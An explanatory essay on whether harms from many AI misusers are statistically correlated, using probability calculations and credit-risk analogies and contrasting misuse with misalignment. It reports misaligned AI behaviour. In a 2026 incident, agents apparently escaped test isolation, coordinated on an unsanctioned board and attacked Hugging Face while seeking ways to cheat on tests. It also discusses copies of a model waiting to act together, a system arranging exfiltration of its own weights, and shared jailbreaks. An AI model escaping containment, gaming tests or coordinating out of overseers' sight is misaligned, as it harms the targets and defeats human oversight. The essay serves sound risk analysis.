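# Are harms from many AI misusers statistically independent?

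## The contrast between independent misusers and one misaligned model

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the use of an AI system to cause harm intentionally. For example, a fraudster might have a chatbot write deceptive emails, or a hacking group might use AI agents to attack a company's network. Researchers usually distinguish misuse from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The distinction is mostly about who intends the harm, but it often comes with an assumption that harms from different misusers are statistically independent.

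The contrast assumes that misusers succeed or fail independently. Among a thousand fraudsters, one writes to an address that no longer exists, another's victim calls the bank to check, and a third gets the money. Because each result has its own causes, good and bad luck mostly cancel out and the total loss stays near its yearly average, so a bank that can absorb the average loss can absorb the loss in almost any year. A thousand copies of one misaligned model all have the same fault, so a situation that triggers it in one copy will tend to trigger it in the others. The harms therefore tend to happen together instead of averaging out, and the total varies much more.

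Two misusers are statistically independent if learning that one succeeded doesn't change the probability that the other did. The correlation between their successes, written ρ, is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The usual assumption is that ρ is about 0 for a thousand fraudsters and about 1 for a thousand copies of one misaligned model, but both values need checking. Fraudsters aren't obviously independent, because they can buy their tools from the same sellers, write to people who use the same software, and face the same filters.

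### What counts as misuse and what counts as misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan for highly capable AI, gives widely applicable definitions of misuse and misalignment. It defines misuse as a user intentionally using the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. Taken strictly, this excludes a criminal who uses a tool that other criminals built for crime, because the tool's developer doesn't object. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "malicious use" and requires only that someone use the system to cause harm on purpose. This wider definition is better for questions about correlation, because tools built for crime are one thing that might cause harms from different misusers to be correlated.

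A misuser is a person or group that misuses AI, and a group counts as one misuser if it makes decisions as a unit. This matters more now that one group can direct many AI agents. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had run an espionage campaign using a system of agents built on Anthropic's model Claude. GTG-1002 counts as one misuser regardless of how many agents it used, so if all the agents had failed at once, that would not have shown whether separate misusers fail together.

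Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment only if the AI system "knowingly" causes it against the developers' intent. They use "knowingly" in a technical sense, to mean that the harm has an intrinsic reason, which is a factor in the system or its training that its designers would not endorse, such as a training reward for telling people what they want to hear. If the reason is extrinsic, meaning that it lies outside the system, they class the harm as a mistake. For example, a model might joke about death because nobody told it that the user is at a funeral.

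The statistical contrast follows from the definition. Intrinsic reasons are part of the model, so copying the model copies them. Shah and colleagues conclude that misalignment (for particular inputs) can be assessed by examining the model alone, whereas assessing misuse requires looking at the wider setting in which people use it. Settings differ from user to user, so it is natural to infer that misuse does too.

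But whether misuse succeeds also depends partly on the model. Developers use safeguards (training, filters, monitoring and account bans) to try to stop a model from helping with harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. If a jailbreak works for one user, there is at least some reason to think it will work for others prompting the same model. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Users can often remove its safeguards altogether, and the resulting stripped model can be copied as easily as any other file.

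A single event can also fall into both categories. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its own parameters out of the company.

### Why copies of one model would share a fault

The idea that misaligned models would cause correlated harms goes back to an argument by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one will run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Most other organisations will buy or license an existing model. The few that compete will stay close to the recipe that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Later models will also be similar, since developers build them from earlier models or with their help. Hubinger therefore expected the advanced systems in use at any time to be about equally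 aligned or about equally misaligned. If they were misaligned and shared their goals, they could also wait and act all at once, without the small early failure that might have served as a warning.

Critics replied that systems can share an algorithm without sharing aims, because developers fine-tune a general model (train it further on narrower data) differently for different jobs. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly directs it to a task and leaves its underlying goals unchanged. This dispute hardly arises for exact copies, but they still receive different inputs. Shah and colleagues allow that a system's goals may depend on context, with harmful goals active in some settings and harmless ones in others. A ρ of exactly 1 is therefore an exaggeration even here, because copies with the same fault may not all show it at the same time, depending on their inputs.

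Very little of Hubinger's reasoning is specific to misalignment. It starts from the premise that training a model is expensive and copying one is cheap, which is at least as true for criminals as for companies. A fraudster cannot train a leading model and has to use one of the few that exist. Misuse differs from misalignment in that copies of a misaligned model share its aims, while each fraudster who downloads a model has their own.

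### Correlation without coordination

Misusers' successes can be correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together, even if the misusers don't coordinate by planning with one another. For example, two fraudsters in different countries who have never been in contact might find the same jailbreak on the same forum. Both will do well until the developer blocks it, and then both will be stuck. Coordination can also reduce correlation. Two gangs might agree to work in different cities so that an arrest in one doesn't draw police attention to the other, and if the plan works, their successes become less correlated.

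Misaligned copies of a model might be both correlated and coordinated. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) judges copies that secretly plan together to be more dangerous, but argues that AI companies underrate the chance that copies will go wrong together without a plan. That could happen if bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent, or if something in an environment they all use, such as a company's shared codebase, triggers it. Copies that start with benign aims can also become misaligned together during use, according to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, which cites the period when the chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler.

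An incident in July 2026 had elements of both. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. An independent review by METR, a research institute, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly and about 1,200 exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

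The agents clearly coordinated through their messages, and they used exploits that others had posted. But Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat on its test. If so, the agents shared this disposition before they made contact, and the contact built on it. At least 500 of the agents that exchanged messages did not attack Hugging Face directly, so even agents with a strong common tendency behaved differently, though some of the differences may exist because more than one model was involved.

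An assessment of separate misusers should look for a common cause of their harms, since they have no common plan. Police who search for messages between a thousand fraudsters and find none have ruled out a conspiracy, but they have learned much less about whether the fraudsters will all succeed in the same week.

### The four parts of an attack

Listing what an attack requires helps identify common causes. Somebody must want to carry it out (motive) and have the tools and skill to do so (means). The target must have a weakness, such as a software flaw or a person who will believe a lie. The defences that could stop the attack must also fail.

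Phishing, the use of deceptive messages or websites to trick people into giving up passwords and other sensitive data, shows how differently the four can behave. Suppose a thousand fraudsters are trying to steal wages:

- Their motives have nothing to do with one another. One is in debt, one works for a gang, one is seventeen and bored.
- For means, all of them use copies of the same stripped model to write their emails.
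- The opening is a payroll website that many employers use, whose login page asks for a password and nothing more.
- The defence is an email filter that these employers all buy from one supplier, and it fails to catch what the model writes.

Suppose a thousand unconnected fraudsters use the same model to write emails. If the supplier notices and updates the model to stop them, they all fail together. If someone instead alters the model so that its emails pass a filter that used to block them, they all benefit together. Their results are correlated in both cases, even though their motives still vary. Someone who looked only at the fraudsters' backgrounds, motives and lack of connection would have missed this correlation and called them independent.

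An attack needs all four parts, which limits the effect of any one part that attackers share. If only one fraudster in a hundred acts in a given month, two particular fraudsters will seldom succeed in the same month even when the filter blocks nothing, though the total across a large crowd can still vary a lot. If nearly all of them act every week, their success depends almost entirely on the filter. A shared cause therefore links individual attackers' outcomes most clearly when the parts they don't share are usually in place.

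Motives are not always separate either, since one piece of news can anger or tempt many people at once. Failures of defence may also cluster for some time. Shah and colleagues observe that societies limit serious deliberate harm by making it difficult and, through policing and the threat of prison, unattractive, and that these institutions take time to adapt to a new technology. Every misuser who acts during that lag benefits from it. Whether the lag makes harms correlated or only raises the level of crime depends on how it ends. Slow, steady improvement would gradually lower every misuser's chance of success, whereas a defence that arrives or breaks in a single day would change all their chances at once.

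### Independent over what period, for which harm, and given what knowledge?

Whether misusers are independent depends on three things, one of which is the period over which harm is counted. The same misusers can be strongly correlated by the week and much less so by the year. For example, if a jailbreak works for two weeks, misusers who depend on it do well together in those weeks and badly in the next two, so weekly totals swing. Over ten years, many such jailbreaks might open and close. If they do so at unrelated times, the swings partly cancel and yearly totals are steadier.

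Types of harm also differ in which shared factors they depend on. Many organisations run the same software, so different attackers can exploit the same vulnerability. Attacks that require a laboratory or physical access to a victim depend more on things attackers can't download. The number of successes also matters more for some harms than for others. The damage from payroll fraud depends almost entirely on whether ten attempts succeed or a thousand. A single successful attack with a contagious pathogen could be catastrophic, so the chance of a second in the same month matters less.

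Whether the fraudsters' successes are independent depends on what the observer knows, and this is the condition people most often leave out. An engineer at the email company who knows that the filter is failing learns nothing more about one fraudster from another's success. Only each fraudster's own luck is still unknown, so the successes are independent given what the engineer knows. An insurer who doesn't know the state of the filter learns a lot from the first few thefts and should expect more. Both are reasoning correctly about the same thousand people. Anyone planning a year ahead is in the insurer's position, since nobody can say which jailbreaks will be circulating by then or which filters will have failed.

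Sharing a tool therefore does not by itself make its users' crimes correlated. If a tool permanently raised every fraudster's chance of a successful theft from 2% to 4%, and everyone knew this, the expected number of thefts would double but the fraudsters would be as independent as before. Correlation arises when people don't know whether the tool will work, or when it works at some times and not at others. A rise in AI-assisted crime is weak evidence of correlation on its own, because it fits a thousand independent misusers with better tools about as well as it fits a thousand whose crimes rise and fall together.

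There are three views on how much this matters. The first is that misuse harms come from many people with different aims and targets, so institutions can absorb them much as they absorb other crime. The second is that common models, tools and defences make the harms correlated, so a long quiet record is weak evidence of how bad the worst future month will be. The third is that independence is the wrong question. One possible basis for this view is Richard Ngo's proposal, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, to stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment.

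## How a shared cause changes the arithmetic

How much these views differ in practice depends on how far a shared cause can change the total harm, and school mathematics is enough to work that out. Suppose there are N misusers and each has the same chance, p, of succeeding in a given year. Suppose also that every success does the same amount of harm, so a year's harm is just the number of successes. (In reality many attacks at once might do more damage than the same attacks spread out, in which case clustering is worse than these figures suggest.)

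### The mean and the spread

Each misuser contributes p successes a year on average, so N misusers contribute Np. With 1,000 misusers and p = 0.01, the mean is 10 successes a year. Correlation alone does not change the mean, because averages add whether or not the misusers have anything in common.

A shared cause does change the spread. Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. If a misuser scores 1 for a success, which has probability p, and 0 for a failure, the mean score is p. The score is 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

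Take two misusers and call their distances from the mean a and b. The squared distance of their total from its mean is (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. The averages of a² and b² are the two separate variances, and the average of ab is the covariance. The covariance is positive if the misusers tend to succeed in the same years, and zero if they are independent, because the positive and negative values of ab then cancel. Variances therefore add for independent quantities but not always for others, as explained in Kellogg School of Management's *Random Variability*. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p).

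For N misusers, the square of the total has N terms like a² and N(N − 1) terms like ab. The textbook chapter *Symmetry and Indicators* counts them the same way. Adding them up gives

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Under independence, ρ is 0, the bracket equals 1, and the variance is Np(1 − p). When ρ is positive, the bracket grows quickly with N. With 1,000 misusers, the variance has 1,000 squared terms and 999,000 cross terms, so a correlation of only 0.001 roughly doubles it. Someone comparing misusers two at a time would almost certainly miss a correlation that small.

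Correlations can also be negative, as with the two gangs that agree to work in different cities, but they can't all be strongly negative in a large group. A variance is never below zero, so ρ cannot be below −1/(N − 1), as the worked solution to *Ex. 15.1*, a statistics exercise, notes. For a thousand misusers, that limit is about −0.001.

The same formula gives the effective number of misusers, meaning how many independent misusers would have the same relative spread (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). For the correlated crowd, variance divided by the square of the mean is (1 − p)/(Np) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]. For M independent misusers it is (1 − p)/(Mp). These are equal when

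M = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The effective number is N when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For any positive ρ, it can't exceed 1/ρ, however many misusers there are. If ρ is 0.05, a hundred misusers and a million misusers both have an effective number below 20. This weakens the argument that misuse harms average out because there are so many misusers, since beyond a certain point more misusers add to the harm without making it any steadier.

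### A thousand misusers, with and without a shared cause

Suppose 1,000 misusers each have a 1% chance of success per year. If they are independent, the mean number of successes per year is 10, the variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 9.9, and the standard deviation is about 3. Roughly 96% of years would have between 4 and 16 successes.

Now suppose that they all rely on one tool, which works well in one year in ten and hardly at all in the rest. In years when the tool works well, p is 0.091 and there are 91 successes on average. In the other years, p is 0.001 and there is 1 success on average. The long-run mean is 0.1 × 91 + 0.9 × 1 = 10 successes a year, the same as before.

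We can find ρ from the probability that any two of the misusers both succeed. In a bad year, that probability is 0.091 × 0.091, or about 0.0083, and in an ordinary year it is one in a million. The average, weighted by how often each kind of year occurs, is 0.000829. If the two misusers were independent, it would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The difference, 0.000729, is the covariance. Dividing it by p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the average p of 0.01, gives a ρ of about 0.074.

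O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, proves the general rule behind this calculation. For yes-or-no outcomes that share an uncertain p with mean m, ρ is the variance of p divided by m(1 − m). The covariance found from the pairs equals the variance of p.

Putting 0.074 into the formula multiplies the variance by about 75, to 738. The standard deviation is then about 27 and the effective number of misusers about 13. About 729 of the 738 comes from differences between bad and ordinary years, and only about 9 from the luck of individual misusers. A forecaster who knew everything about the misusers' personal circumstances but nothing about the tool could therefore explain almost none of the variation in the total.

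Even a correlation of 0.074 matters when successes are rare. Bad years contain 91% of all successes, so if one misuser is known to have succeeded, there is a 91% chance that the year is a bad one. This raises the chance that a specific second misuser also succeeded from 1% to about 8.3%.

Banks have the same problem with loans, and much of the relevant mathematics comes from work on loan defaults. Companies that have never dealt with one another can fail together because they depend on the same prices or customers. Schönbucher (2000), in *Factor Models for Portfolio Credit Risk*, lists 22 defaults by American oil companies between 1982 and 1986, among other clusters. He also shows that when defaults are rare, the chance that one borrower defaults given that another has depends almost entirely on the default correlation, ρ. If each borrower's default probability, p, is 1% and ρ is 10%, that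 chance is 10.9%.

Adding more misusers of the same tool would hardly change the effective number, which is still below 14 with 10,000 of them. Splitting the original thousand between two tools that fail and recover at unrelated times would double it to about 27. The correlation between two misusers depends on how far their chances of success move together, as lecture notes from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, show for borrowers, so two misusers of different tools would have a correlation of zero. The total is steadier when there are more separate causes, and the number of misusers is a poor guide to how many there are.

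### Why a very bad year becomes likelier and a year with any harm becomes less likely

Suppose a bank or a police force can cope with up to 49 successes a year. With independent misusers, the chance of 50 or more in a year is less than one in a billion billion. With the shared tool, it is about 10%, because nearly every bad year reaches 50 and an ordinary year almost never does.

For an attack with a contagious pathogen, the chance of at least one success matters most. The probability that a thousand independent misusers all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%. With the shared tool, at least one success is practically certain in a bad year, but the chance is only about 63% in an ordinary year. The overall chance is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 63%, or about 67%.

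The chances move in opposite directions because the average is fixed at 10. If one year in ten has 91 successes, the other nine can average only one each. A single success is enough to make a year harmful, so the other 90 in the bad year add nothing to the chance of at least one success. Spread over other years, they might have turned harmless years into harmful ones. Schönbucher found the same pattern in loans, where years with very few defaults and years with very many both become more common as dependence grows.

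So correlation makes payroll fraud more dangerous to an insurer with limited reserves, but for the same average number of successes, it lowers the yearly chance that someone releases a pathogen. The size of that reduction depends on how often attempts succeed. If the average were one success every hundred years instead of ten a year, two successes would rarely fall in the same year anyway, so moderate clustering would barely change the chance of at least one.

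More correlation can also make a very bad year less likely. With complete correlation, all thousand misusers succeed in one year in a hundred and nobody succeeds in the other ninety-nine. The chance of 50 or more successes is then 1%, lower than the 10% in the shared-tool case, although the bad year is eleven times worse. If the mean is 10 successes a year, at most a fifth of years can have 50 or more, because a fifth of years with 50 successes each would already account for the whole average.

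### The same correlation can go with different worst years

The mean and ρ determine the standard deviation and the effective number, but not how bad the worst years are. Suppose the shared tool works well in only one year in a hundred, with p at about 0.279 in that year and about 0.0073 in the others. The mean is still 10, ρ is still 0.074, and the effective number is still 13. But the chance of 50 or more successes is now 1% instead of 10%, and a year when the tool works well averages about 279 successes instead of 91. The chance of at least one success is back above 99.9%, because the other years now average about seven.

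Frey and McNeil (2002), in *VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks*, found this problem in models that banks used. They applied three standard models to 1,000 borrowers who each had a 5% chance of default, with the same correlation between defaults (about 0.026) in each model. All three gave an average of 50 defaults. They also gave roughly similar estimates of the number of defaults that would be exceeded in only one year in a hundred (162 to 175), but their estimates for one year in a thousand ranged from 218 to 265. With a correlation of about 0.058, the one-in-a-thousand estimates ranged from 340 to 445.

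The effective number has the same limitation. Thirteen independent misusers match only the crowd's relative spread. With a 1% chance each, they would have at least one success in only about 12% of years, compared with 67% in the shared-tool case. For a harm where one success is enough, or where a fixed number of successes would overwhelm the defences, the chance of harm has to be calculated from how often the shared cause occurs and how high p goes when it does.

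### Moving harm between years and adding to it

The shared tool in the main example makes ordinary years less harmful than they would be with independent misusers, because p has to fall to 0.001 in nine years to balance the jump to 0.091 in the tenth. That could describe fraudsters who gave up their old methods for an unreliable tool, but not a typical new jailbreak, which gives misusers an extra option while it works and takes nothing away the rest of the time.

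Suppose instead that p is 0.01 in ordinary years, as it was for the independent misusers, and that in one year in ten a jailbreak raises it to 0.091. The mean number of successes rises from 10 to about 18. The chance of 50 or more is again about 10%, but the chance of at least one stays above 99.99% instead of falling as it did in the earlier example. Here correlation comes with additional harm and makes no year safer.

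The higher mean doesn't explain the very bad years, though. If p were about 0.018 every year and the misusers were independent, the mean would also be 18, but the chance of 50 or more successes would be less than one in a billion. The extra successes average eight a year, but they are dangerous to an institution with limited capacity because they all arrive in one year out of ten. Schönbucher's figures for 100 borrowers show a similar effect. If each borrower has a 5% chance of default and defaults are independent, only one year in a thousand has more than 13 defaults. Doubling each borrower's chance of default raises that threshold to 20. Keeping the chance at 5% but adding a 10% correlation between the values of the firms' assets raises it to 27.

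| 1,000 misusers | Mean | Standard deviation | Effective number | At least 1 success | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.01 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically 0 |
| Shared tool, one year in ten | 10 | 27 | 13 | 67% | 10% |
| Shared tool, one year in a hundred | 10 | 27 | 13 | 99.9% | 1% |
| Complete correlation | 10 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreak on top of p = 0.01 | 18 | 25 | 29 | over 99.99% | 10% |
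| Independent, p = 0.018 | 18 | 4 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically 0 |

The jailbreak case has a lower ρ than the one-year-in-ten tool (0.033 against 0.074) and a higher effective number (29 against 13). But its bad years are just as bad, and its ordinary years have ten times as many successes. Ranking the two by correlation alone would therefore wrongly make the jailbreak look less harmful. A report that a new tool makes misuse more correlated is incomplete without an estimate of how the tool changes the average number of successes.

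### Conditional independence and not knowing p

In all of these calculations, the misusers are independent once the kind of year is known. Statisticians call this conditional independence. It explains how the engineer who knew the state of the email filter and the insurer who didn't could both be right. Schönbucher's loan models have the same structure, with the state of the economy in place of the filter.

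The unknown fact can also be constant. Suppose p is the same every year and the misusers never influence one another, but a planner doesn't know whether p is 0.001 or 0.091 and gives the higher figure a 10% chance. The planner's forecast for next year is the same as for the shared tool, with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 27 and a 10% chance of 50 or more successes. Here the correlation is only in the planner's estimates, which rise with each reported success.

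The general result goes back to *La prévision*, a 1937 paper by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a forecaster regards the misusers as interchangeable, so that swapping any two of them would leave the forecast unchanged, however long the list. De Finetti's theorem shows that this forecaster must reason as if there were some unknown p and the misusers were independent once p is given. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. O'Neill explains that, as a result, the correlation ρ is never negative for this forecaster, and for yes-or-no outcomes it is zero only if p is known for certain.

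O'Neill's example is a Belgian euro coin that landed heads in 140 of 250 spins. One spin has no effect on the next, but after those results, a statistician who suspects a slight bias in an unknown direction should put the chance of heads on the next spin at about 50.5% rather than 50%. The correlation between spins is only 0.0004, which hardly matters for one coin, but the same correlation among a thousand misusers would add 40% to the variance of their total harm.

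Statisticians disagree about how to describe this. Those who treat p as a fixed but unknown constant call the outcomes independent and say that past results only help to estimate p. De Finetti, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics*, took the theorem as a reason to do without hypotheses about underlying chances. The choice of description makes no difference to somebody setting aside reserves for next year, because the forecast has the same spread either way. Even if the misusers don't affect one another, that is a poor reason to expect a total close to the average.

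The source of the correlation matters for longer plans. If the shared tool works or fails afresh each year, ten years bring 100 successes on average with a standard deviation of about 86, because good and bad years partly cancel. If p is fixed but unknown, the ten-year total will be close to either 10 or 910, and the standard deviation is about 270. The fixed case is much worse for anyone who must commit to a ten-year budget today, but its uncertainty is easier to reduce, because a single year's count, near 1 or near 91, would almost settle which p is true. When the tool works or fails afresh each year, past counts don't help predict whether it will work next year.

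## The case that misuse harms are scattered and can be absorbed

The most reassuring of the three views is that AI misuse will resemble ordinary crime, with many offenders, fairly steady total harm and institutions that get better at dealing with it. The first argument for this view is that misusers have little in common. A romance scammer who writes in German, a gang that looks for hospitals with outdated servers and a teenager who wants to deface a school website differ in motive, skill, target and country, and nothing obvious makes them act in the same month. The police mostly catch criminals one at a time. Criminals also compete for victims and have good reason to distrust one another, so a method that works may spread slowly.

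These differences make total harm less variable even if some misusers share a cause. Suppose that 1,000 misusers fall into 20 groups of 50, perhaps by language and type of target. The harms from any two misusers in the same group have a correlation of 0.05, and harms from different groups are uncorrelated. Each misuser's harm is then correlated with that of only 49 others, so correlation multiplies the variance of total harm by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5. If the correlation were 0.05 between all 1,000, the multiplier would be 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The effective number of independent misusers is about 290 with the separate groups and about 20 without them.

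When misusers act at different times, institutions also have a chance to learn from earlier attacks. If a bank works out in February how a thief got in during January, another thief who tries the same trick in December will probably fail. The first thief's success has then lowered the second's chances, which is slightly better for the bank than if the two thefts were independent. Competition has a similar effect when two thieves are after the same account.

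### Larger actors checking smaller ones

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a version of this argument in a 2024 letter defending open-source AI (roughly, open-weight models). He wrote, as TIME reported, that if everyone has similar generations of models, governments and institutions with more computing power will be able to check bad actors who have less. For example, a fraudster might run a few copies of a model, while a large bank could run thousands of copies of the same model to detect fraud. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent, and that authoritarian states could use such models to hold on to power. This is a serious objection to the letter, but it concerns what large actors will do and doesn't address whether the harms from small ones average out.

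Zuckerberg restated the argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He still expects defenders to get more intelligence "from the same models" because they have more computing power, but now adds that some will also have more advanced models. Meta's releases are consistent with this. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open-source AI models again* (2026), the company trained its new Glimmer models to learn from Muse Spark, a larger model it keeps proprietary. Zuckerberg also proposes that AI companies give the government versions of new models that are still in training, so it can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the final version.

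He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, where he says there are few precedents to learn from. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps, he suggests, because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. He would focus on controlling physical materials and change strategy if harmful cases began to appear, a plan that only works if the early cases are small enough to learn from.

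Zuckerberg implies that misuse harms are independent without saying so, both in the 2026 essay and in the passage that TIME quotes from the letter. He compares a large defender with a small attacker and then generalises to all small attackers, which requires the defender's advantage to hold against nearly all of them in nearly every year. Extra computing power helps a bank catch a larger share of fraud on average, but if every copy of its model misses the same trick, running more copies may not help much.

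### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument less on computing power and more on institutions. They argue that a model usually can't detect a harmful request, because the harm depends on context the model doesn't have. A marketer and a phisher, for example, may send identical requests for a persuasive email. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream, where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, these include email filters, browser warnings, operating system security features and staff training. For biological weapons, they include checks on people who order dangerous materials.

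If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, shared jailbreaks matter less than they might seem to. A jailbreak that defeats a model's safeguards for everyone can only add the misuse that those safeguards were stopping. If they were stopping little, the jailbreak barely changes misusers' chances of success, so it creates little correlation between them. Narayanan and Kapoor do allow that safeguards hinder casual misusers, so a jailbreak could still make a real difference for that group.

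Several layers of defence also limit the damage one shared failure can do. Suppose an attack has to get past a filter, a browser warning and a trained employee, and each stops 80% of what reaches it. Of 1,000 attempts, about 8 succeed. If the filter fails everywhere on the same day, about 40 succeed, five times as many but still a small share. If all three layers fail together, all 1,000 succeed.

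The layers therefore need to fail for different reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that they will. They warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its flaws in all of them, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. This is part of their argument against nonproliferation policies, which restrict powerful AI to a few actors and so would leave more people dependent on the same few models. They treat shared failure as a danger that policy can reduce or increase, which is different from claiming that harms are independent.

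They restated their position in 2026 in the Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They argue that nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience (the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm) spreads defences across society. Their main precedent is computer security. When worms began to cause billions of dollars in damage, the response was better operating systems, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, with no restrictions on who could use a computer. For years, automated tools have also searched for flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these tools freely, but the tools became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

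Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended now, and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access delays attackers by months at most. Finally, they point out that an attacker can use a new AI capability without going through organisations' slow process of adopting technology. This last concession seems to me the most damaging, because slow adoption is central to their account of AI's economic effects. If criminals adopt a new model in weeks and most organisations take years, nearly all defenders are behind at the same time.

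### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as air filters, quickly made vaccines and secure software. He wants to do this without giving more power to a central authority. He set out the idea in an essay that Roberts (2023) covered for Fortune, and updated it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

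The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that strong AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone has built these defences. In response, he suggests legal liability for users of AI and for the companies that develop and supply it. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to allow more time to prepare.

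*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the idea to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, and he thinks a reduction of roughly that size would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. But the full reduction depends on all three defences working. If one cyberattack disabled both the air systems and the infection tests, only the factor of 1.5 from immunity would be left.

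Buterin says his defences work only if a hostile AI can't hack every country's or city's protection at once, and if local authorities outside its control run physical security. He worries that governments could "get lazy" and all depend on one supplier, the software company Palantir. He therefore treats independence as something to build into defences rather than a fact about attackers. His scenario has one hostile AI instead of many misusers, but the same defences should help against both, since an air filter works no matter who released the pathogen.

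Variety among defenders may be hard to get. One commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Buterin's more recent proposals rely less on variety. In May 2026, Bankless reported, he argued that AI will make formal verification one of the most important tools in security. Formal verification uses mathematical proofs to ensure that software behaves as intended. A proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw protects everyone who runs it, so in this case defenders would benefit from sharing software.

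### What the argument depends on, and whether it survives mild correlation

None of these writers claims that misusers are strictly independent, and nobody else seems to defend that claim either. The argument can do without it, but it does need four weaker conditions:

- There must be many misusers, with no small group causing most of the harm. If three gangs account for most losses, the total depends on how those three do.
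- Each success must do limited harm. Suppose 999 successes in 1,000 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $10 million. With ten successes a year, half of the long-run loss comes from an event that happens about once a century, so yearly totals are unpredictable even if misusers are completely independent. A single misuser who could cause a catastrophe would break this condition altogether.
- Most defences must not fail together, or at least not all the layers of defence at once.
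- Defenders must have time to respond. If a new flaw makes every misuser five times as likely to succeed, it adds about 15% to the year's harm when defenders close it in two weeks. It doubles the year's harm if they take three months, and multiplies it by five if it stays open all year.

The argument still holds with some correlation. Suppose an institution wants successes to exceed its capacity in no more than one year in a thousand. It needs capacity for 21 successes a year if it faces the thousand independent misusers in the earlier example, who average 10. Now suppose that everyone's chance of success is 0.5% in half of all years and 1.5% in the other half. The average is still 10, but ρ is about 0.0025 and the variance is about three and a half times as large. The institution now needs capacity for 27, which is more expensive but hardly a different kind of problem.

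A ρ of 0.0025 can also come from a shared tool that works well in only one year in a hundred, with about 60 successes in that year and 9 or 10 in each of the others. The institution then needs capacity for 69 successes in a year. About nine decades in ten would contain no such year, and their records would look like those of independent misusers. With the tool from the earlier example, which worked well in one year in ten and gave a ρ of 0.074, the institution needs capacity for 113.

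The argument still holds under weak correlation if shared failures are frequent and mild, because institutions see them often and can plan for them. It is much weaker if shared failures are rare and severe, even when ρ is equally small. Narayanan and Kapoor's layers and Buterin's local defences are both ways to make shared failures less severe, and that probably supports this view better than pointing out how much misusers differ.

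### Lawful defenders and unprotected targets

One objection is that defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to obey the law. An attacker can work from hacked servers and pay for help with stolen money. A security company generally can't break into the computer attacking its client, and police have limited powers outside their own country. Defenders must also protect every target, while an attacker can look for the weakest one.

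Legal limits make attacks more likely to succeed, but they apply in good and bad years alike, so they raise the average number of successes without making them cluster. People who hold this view expect a tolerable number of successes rather than none, so it matters little that attackers will always find some weak target.

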